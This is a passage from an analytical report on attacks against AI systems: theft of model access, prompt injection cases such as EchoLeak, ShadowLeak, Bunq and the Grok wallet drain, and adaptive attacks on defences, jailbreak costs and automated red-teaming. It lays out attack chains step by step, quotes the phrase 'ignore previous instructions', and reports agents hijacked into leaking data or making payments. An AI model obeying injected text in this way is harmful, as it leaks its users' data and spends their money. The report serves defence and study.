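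Other victims were left with large bills for stolen AI access. In 2026 Google's security company Mandiant investigated several such thefts in finance, retail, technology and transport, with charges of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In one case a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

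That thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost between $100 and $250, so Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. At almost $2 a request, $60 would pay for only about 30 requests. A ready market raises V in the condition p · V > C, because the thief no longer has to find a use for the stolen access. It also lowers C, because one group can specialise in stealing keys and leave the selling to another.

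Some thieves steal keys to use a model for purposes that its provider forbids. Microsoft, in a lawsuit it expanded in 2025, accused an international group of using stolen keys to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. A stolen key also helps these users avoid being identified, because the provider's records point to the key's owner.

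### Are these attacks on AI?

A sceptic could call all of this ordinary computer crime. TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM much as it attacked tools unrelated to AI. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* acknowledges that scanning for open servers is not new. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, a login security specialist compares LLMjacking to cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remedies, such as keys that expire quickly and spending limits, are also familiar.

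The malicious code in LiteLLM stole passwords and would have worked just as well in a popular library for drawing charts. The OECD's incident monitor still recorded the attack as an AI incident because the library is "part of the AI ecosystem" (OECD, *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems*, 2026). A malicious pickle file similarly attacks the computer of whoever loads it, and may not contain a working model.

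Stolen access is harder to classify. The thief uses an AI service at the owner's expense, but the model gives the same answers it would give the owner, reveals no secrets and isn't copied. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI, includes such thefts. The security company CrowdStrike found that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques it observed in the year to June 2026, as Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

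A single incident can also combine an ordinary software attack with an attack on AI. The broken login at METR was an ordinary software flaw, but the attacker then got an AI agent to reveal a secret, which is an attack on AI under this report's definition. Similarly, someone who uses an open server to write spam is stealing computing power, but they would be attacking the AI system if they got its model to output private documents.

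Some features of these cases are specific to AI. Computation is so expensive that access to a model is worth stealing just to use the model. An attacker with a stolen model key can run up a huge bill within hours, whereas cryptojacking uses up a victim's resources slowly. Poor records of origin also matter more for models, because a model fine-tuned from a flawed one may have the same flaw but not carry the warning about it.

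The opacity of model files has mattered less so far. A backdoor in the parameters could pass all the scanners described here, but the attack disguised as Qwen2 was one line of readable code. Attackers have little reason to hide an attack in the parameters while a simple command still gets past the scanners.

How people classify these cases can greatly affect the apparent growth in attacks on AI. Suppose a company records 100 attempts to fool its models one year and 110 the next, while thefts of its keys rise from 10 to 60. The combined total rises by 55%, although attempts to fool the models rise by only 10%. Counting flagged models and open servers would distort the total even more, because there are tens of thousands of them and most may never have been part of an attack.

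Theft of model access has almost certainly grown. The security company Sysdig claims to have coined "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it saw thieves using stolen accounts to get AI services for free. By 2026, resale services were selling monthly subscriptions and victims faced bills of up to $1 million. The evidence consists of individual cases and a few months of decoy data, so the rate of growth is unknown. Wider exposure explains this growth much better than public attack research or opaque models, because thieves need only a working key or an open server and can use the model as its makers intended.

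## Agents connected to email, code and payments

A company may connect an agent to its mailbox and bank account. An outsider can then try to use those connections through prompt injection, just by placing text where the agent will read it. A stolen key lets a thief use the company's model, but does not necessarily give access to the mailbox or bank account.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

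When a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the program around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page. The model receives all of this as one series of tokens and predicts what should come next. Markers in the series label each piece of text with a role, such as "user" for the request or "tool" for text that a tool fetched. Developers train models to obey the user and to treat text from tools as information. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing outside the model stops it from following an instruction in text labelled "tool".

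Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, and programmers found a reliable fix. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never runs that text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they make no internal distinction between instructions and data. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

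In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role labels affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels.

The researchers then tried the classifiers on a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a public OpenAI model. With the correct labels, the passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, those passages still scored 85% as the model's reasoning and only 2% as the user's words, so the style of the text influenced the scores far more than its label did.

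Confusion about roles helps explain why a line on a web page can work as an attack if it sounds like a request from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, and injections that sound like a user may also be more persuasive in other ways. But Ye and colleagues could predict an attack's success before the model wrote anything, which supports their explanation.

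OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. So a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will miss many attacks.

### EchoLeak, from email to leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found a way to steal information through it by sending the employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the steps:

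1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business. It contains instructions to gather confidential information and put it in a web address.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about, say, a project. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains some of the confidential text.
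4. The program displaying the answer tries to load the image automatically. Its request delivers the confidential text to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so a broken image might have been the only visible sign.

Microsoft had installed a filter for injected prompts and controls on external links and images, but the researchers found a way around each of them. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but the attack could still send data to an outsider by making images load. Few people would think of loading an image as an action by the assistant, so a list of Copilot's powers might have omitted it.

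Aim reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product, but researchers carried it out, and there is no known victim. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service and was well placed to look for signs of an attack, but the flaw was open for about four months after the report, and an attack that imitates normal use would be hard to spot afterwards.

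Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar test on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with a Gmail account connected. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers might have seen nothing unusual.

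In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) calls the combination behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak. An attacker who wants a payment or a deletion doesn't even need the agent to have access to private data.

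### How connections multiply the paths

Suppose an agent reads five kinds of text that outsiders can write: emails, web pages, calendar invitations, shared documents and product reviews. It can also take four sensitive actions: send messages, run code, make payments and delete files. An instruction in any of the five sources could ask for any of the four actions, which gives

5 × 4 = 20 paths

If the owner connects one more source and one more action, there are

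6 × 5 = 30 paths

Connections have risen by 22%, from 9 to 11, while paths have risen by 50%. Adding one source and one action to an agent with m sources and n actions creates m + n + 1 new paths, so the same two additions create more paths in an agent that already has many connections.

These totals show how much a security team has to check, but not how likely an attack is. Some of the paths will be useless to an attacker. All 30 run through the same model, so training it to resist a particular trick could protect every path, but a new trick could also open them all.

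Some of the sources that outsiders can write to are easy to overlook, such as the description of a bank transfer. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a flaw in the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, and they found the flaw in a test rather than a real attack.

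Many people have already given agents the access such attacks require. In a 2026 survey by the investment firm Menlo, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browser and 20% to financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can work with more than 4,000 apps, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

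### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, has made it much easier to connect AI applications to tools and data. Without a shared standard, developers would have to write 200 connectors to link ten applications to 20 tools. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the standard only once, which takes 30 implementations. There are still 200 possible links, and each is a potential path for an attacker.

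Mikelionis's *What Is an MCP Server* describes the server as a program that connects an AI application to a tool, such as a calendar, and gives the application a list of what the tool can do. If the user wants a meeting moved, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives the new time. The application passes the request to the server, which moves the meeting and returns a result for the model to read. The application can also ask the user to approve a request before passing it on.

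Each server has its own connection, so a malicious calendar server can't read the messages that go to an email server. But the model reads the results from both and can copy text from one into a request to the other. An attacker who gets instructions into a calendar invitation could therefore reach the email tool without breaking any of the protocol's rules.

Use of the protocol has grown quickly. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), both lead maintainers of the protocol, report that monthly downloads of its developer kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. As with LiteLLM, repeated automated downloads inflate these figures.

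Tool calls, the requests that models make through the protocol, are a better measure of use. Claude was handling more than 1.2 billion a month in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August. It gives no January figure, so the growth may have started from a small base.

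There are also many MCP servers, but most use involves only a few. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026, with installation counts for 24,806 of them. The ten most popular accounted for about 65% of the measured installations. A flaw in one of those ten would matter much more than flaws in thousands of rarely used servers.

Exposure seems to have grown faster than attacks. Google found that malicious injections rose 32% over three months. At that rate, they would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), whereas downloads of the MCP kits grew nearly eightfold. The comparison is rough because it extends three months of data to a year and because most attacks on agents may not be on public web pages.

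Widespread attacks on AI agents may still be coming. David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had reduced the risk. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way and that a similar wave of breaches could follow.

### Instructions found on live websites

In April 2026 Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a list of injected instructions found on live websites. One gave an agent the steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another was meant to direct donations to a payment link, and a third contained a command to delete files, apparently from a backup folder.

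Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several look like jokes or self-promotion. One page told AI systems that copyright law barred them from answering questions about it and that they should write a poem about corn instead. A hidden line on a personal website asked for credit for the site's author, suggested contacting him about consulting, and told the AI to keep adding the word "cows". A page that asked for a secret API key also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so the page may have been part of a game.

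Sewani concludes that every case ends with an agent taking a real action. The post shows the instructions but doesn't identify any agent that followed them or anyone who lost money. Forcepoint, which sells web and data security, ends the post by saying that its customers are protected.

The two websites that Zscaler reported in July, mentioned earlier, look more like the work of criminals. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* explains that the first, the one with the fake licence fee, was disguised as documentation for a Python library. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would be likely to find it. In hidden text, the owner told the agent that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error. Human visitors saw a similar demand, so this was an ordinary scam extended to agents.

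The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text with instructions for AI systems to treat the copy as the official site and rank it first in searches for DeBank.

Four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test made the payment, two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google. Zscaler wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure, so it removed protections that a careful owner would have in place. It gave its test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and told it to operate independently. The test used no real money. The result doesn't mean that 15% of agents in use would have paid, because Zscaler counted each model once, however many people use it.

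No model accepted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real one to compare. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when reading it alongside other websites but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when reading it alone.

Zscaler doesn't identify a victim of either campaign. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small sum on the page. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses" (*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, 2026), but Zscaler's post doesn't support this. A count of losses based on such entries would include a laboratory test. Zscaler and Forcepoint both sell services that detect these pages, but they published the web addresses, so others could at least check that the instructions existed.

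### A loss and a near miss

At least one prompt injection has caused a transfer of real money. In May 2026 someone on X sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply contained a command for Bankrbot, an automated trading bot, which carried it out. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the bot transferred 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The AI Incident Database also lists the case. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that the attacker returned most of the money.

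Decoding a message is a normal thing to ask of a chatbot. The more serious mistake was letting a bot with access to a wallet treat anything Grok posted as a genuine order. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* identifies three missing protections, none of which would have required a better language model: a list of approved recipients, spending limits and confirmation by a person.

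In October 2026 the company Forever Security said it had found instructions planted in a file named AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents look in files with this name for directions about a project. The planted instructions were to install a malicious package and send out login tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company couldn't establish how the file had arrived, but suspects that a website placed it in the Downloads folder. Coding agents are designed to follow such files, so their makers have no obvious bug to fix.

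Other losses may have gone unnoticed, especially data theft, which leaves the original in place. But with billions of tool calls a month, the small number of known victims suggests that successful attacks on agents were still rare in 2026, or that most were too small to report.

### Designing for a model that someone will fool

David C recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and using ordinary software to limit the consequences. He endorses a rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. If a company wouldn't let a stranger open its customer database, an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open it either.

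If applied strictly, the rule would prevent some of the tasks that people want agents to do. For example, an agent couldn't read a supplier's invoice and then pay it, because the supplier has no right to take money from the company's account. Owners therefore have to decide which exceptions are worth the risk.

The simplest limit is to leave a tool unconnected. Taking payments away from the agent with 20 paths removes five of them, but its owner then has to pay the bills. A narrower permission keeps the agent more useful. An agent might draft emails for its user to send, or pay only suppliers already on a list. The list would block payments to a scammer's new account, but it would also delay payment to a new plumber until someone added him. Bonifacic reports that dots can use only read-only tools when they work in the background. A dot can therefore find a bargain overnight but can't buy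 it.

An agent with read-only access can still leak data, as EchoLeak showed. Spending limits don't stop small fraudulent payments either. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers may have asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual limits. Under a limit of $20 a day, a fooled agent could still make six payments of $3. The limit keeps each victim's loss small, but a scammer with thousands of victims could still profit.

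Developers can also separate untrusted content from everything else. One way is to mark outside text as data, which David C says makes injection harder. But these markers are labels, and Ye and colleagues found that style can override labels. Keeping the text away from the model is more reliable but can make the model less useful. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot might then miss relevant information. For example, an employee who asked what a customer had complained about could get an answer that ignored the customer's emails.

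OpenAI offers a similar choice in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, announced in February 2026. The mode can limit or switch off risky features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*. This removes one way for attackers to extract stolen data, but the user may also lose the ability to look up current news.

An owner can keep every source and action but divide them between two agents. If one agent has three sources and two actions, and the other has the remaining two sources and two actions, the number of paths is

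3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10

which is half the original 20. Tasks that need both agents then become awkward. If one reads invoices and the other makes payments, something has to carry information between them. If the first agent can write freely to the second, an attacker's instructions can travel in the message and the missing paths return. The owner could allow only an amount and an account number to pass. This would block a hidden command to delete files, but not a false account number.

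The remaining option is for the agent to ask a person for approval before any consequential action. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, require the user's approval and a biometric check, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. A dot can also make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shops' websites, so the article advises setting one rule that covers every payment method.

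If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read, its owner spends ten minutes a day reading them. People are likely to look for ways to avoid this. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a YouTuber, Matt Robb, whose personal agent, Meta's Muse, sent his home address to everyone who made an offer on things he was selling. He had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time" without realising what it would cover. No attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could use the same standing permission.

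Approval also depends on the user recognising a bad request. A request to buy a $3 key to fix a programming error sounds plausible, and the scam Zscaler found also targeted human developers. In EchoLeak, the user was never asked for approval, because nobody had thought that loading an image needed permission.

Companies have a commercial reason to make agents ask for approval less often, since an agent that keeps interrupting saves its user less work. Pratidin Time, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI plans to gradually replace approval of each purchase with limits that users set in advance on amounts, product types and times of day. A fooled agent could then spend up to those limits without asking. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems where even that loss is unacceptable.

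## Whether attacking is getting cheaper than defending

Spending limits and approval steps reduce the damage when someone fools an agent. How often agents are fooled depends on the model and the defences around it, and developers have worked hard on both.

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing a product, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. A defence that stops 99 attacks still fails if the hundredth works. Attackers can also keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

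Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen as an agent. A single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Extra safeguards cut the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without those safeguards, so persistence doesn't always help an attacker.

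### Adversarial training and its price

The best-studied defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after an attacker has made the worst change the rules allow:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one input.

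Suppose one set of parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on an ordinary picture and 3.0 on the worst altered version, while a second set gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would lead to the first set and adversarial training to the second, which has a higher loss on the ordinary picture.

Finding the worst change takes a lot of computing power. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that making a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network. To save computing power, its experiments used only a quarter of the usual test pictures. In training, a developer has to repeat the search every time the model processes a picture. If the search takes ten passes in each direction and the normal update takes one, training takes about 11 times as much computing power.

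*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy models lose through adversarial training. It compares 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with models that had no such training. On CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used in the experiments on fragile features, the most robust model classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly when an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, which means it still gets about a quarter wrong. On unaltered pictures it gets 93.6% right, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors when nobody is attacking.

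Some of that gap comes from differences in design. On average, the 98 models tested under these rules had ordinary accuracy 12.0 percentage points below that of the best undefended model, but 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar design. One hybrid, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came within 4.3 points of the best undefended model.

A company would also be paying for protection against a narrow kind of attack. The 75% figure covers only small changes to colour values. The attackers who cropped and blurred phishing pages did not keep to that limit.

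Language models have no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on an attacker's changes, because an attacker who controls a web page can put any text on it. A developer can train the model only on attacks that a person or program has already produced.

### Twelve defences and their second test

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing attacks for them, including seven of nine in 2018. Developers of later defences knew this and tried to test their own work with such adaptive attacks. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues still got around 13 of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy would have worked against all 13, so a standard test could have missed some of the weaknesses.

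Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose methods not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put extensive resources into improving them.

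| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Checking for signs of an injection with a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; MELON 95% |

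The clearest reversal was for MetaSecAlign, where the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they were developed without knowing how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew.

More than 500 people took part in an attack competition. On a selected set of tasks and defences, they collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

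These results don't show how much an attack costs. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of rented processors can defeat it in a day. That standard is sensible for developers, but a thief hoping to make $200 might not rent the cluster, so a defence that fails this test could still prevent a lot of crime. Nasr and colleagues also say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections researchers have found on real websites are unsophisticated.

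### When more training examples don't help

According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has made models meaningfully robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against them during training. Training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that training on a larger set can leave an agent easier to hijack than training on a smaller one.

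Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. In the worst case, the attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

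The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in all but one of the four, the agents differed by only one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. Training also did not make the agents easier to hijack than before. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on the untrained Qwen3-4B.

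He and colleagues think the larger collection contained too much repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it gets the same reward for rewording it. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording rather than technique. A vendor that says it has trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks may therefore have covered only a few tricks.

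The training also made some agents worse at ordinary tasks. The second model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 40% of these tasks before training and between 15% and 30% afterwards. An agent can avoid an attack by giving up whenever it sees a suspicious email, but then it fails to do the work its owner wanted.

The method proposed by He and colleagues rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On each of three models trained this way, attackers who could revise their injections over about 250 attempts hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks. Qwen3-4B also completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before the training. Outsiders have yet to design attacks specifically for this defence, and the 12 defences in the table also looked strong until someone designed attacks for them.

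### Models that are harder to hijack

The newest commercial models resist prompt injection much better than most of their competitors. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios in which an agent could leak data, delete files or spend money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

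| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's weakest area was operating a computer through its screen, at 4.1%.

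Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The main limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models, but nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1.

Opus 5's results show how quickly such scores can become outdated. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September, the rate for the same model was 4.8% on Gray Swan's newer set, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic's testing conditions had also changed, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

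Extra layers of protection reduce the risk further. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time. Anthropic then added one layer that looks for instructions in incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But the layers may share a weakness, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could get past several filters combined. A layer that checks actions should help more than a second text filter, because an injection that looks harmless still has to produce a harmful action.

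In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate depended heavily on how the attack arrived. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, but on an average of 3.77% of injections hidden in content that an agent processes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second rate matters more to someone whose agent reads email from strangers.

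### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has estimated C for one kind of attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which they define as working on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026, they tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on four leading models. They had generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and experts had put together the other 500.

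| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. In this first version, Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. An attacker using this method would therefore probably spend at least $14,000, but a different method might be cheaper.

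A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that experts had found for Grok 4.3, but did no better in the other four fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, credits the two strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

Davies gives a similar explanation in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute. On one model, the team got past the safeguards on some harmful requests in about ten minutes but needed about five hours for certain biological requests, a subject the developer had chosen to protect. Even so, the team eventually found universal jailbreaks for every leading model it tested.

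Tests that allow only one message can make a model look safer than it is. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate in longer conversations rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in longer conversations than with single prompts. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its 88% failure rate.

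### Automated attackers

AI systems can now devise attacks that work on well-defended models, and in at least one 2026 test they did much better than people. In February, the AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

Automated attacks are improving quickly. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of a set of image-model defences written as teaching exercises, but far fewer of those in real research code. Later that year, the human competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study still beat the automated search. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI built an automated attacker to improve its own defences. By July 2026, this attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt injection test, compared with 13% for human testers attacking the same model.

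OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside several defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for making a defender fail and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. This resembles adversarial training, with a second model searching for the worst case. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which should reduce the repetition that He and colleagues found in other tools.

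OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals. The 0.05% failure rate is limited evidence of robustness, though, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same program that later tested it.

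GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used the results on the live machine, where it got an expensive item's price cut to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal with a similar program and a good enough simulation of the target could also practise without warning the target's owner.

Google also tests Gemini with programs that write an injection, measure how well it works and revise it. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says the company doesn't expect any single defence to solve the problem and combines this testing with monitoring and ordinary security measures.

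Automation gives developers advantages that most attackers lack. They can see inside their own models, run millions of attacks without losing their account, and fix a weakness for every customer at once. OpenAI used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, and it keeps the program private. A small company can't match that, but it can rent a model from a company that has done the work. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model has less protection, and an attacker can practise on a private copy. Cisco's earlier study of eight such models found that attacks over long conversations succeeded more than 90% of the time against one of them.

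### Which term has moved

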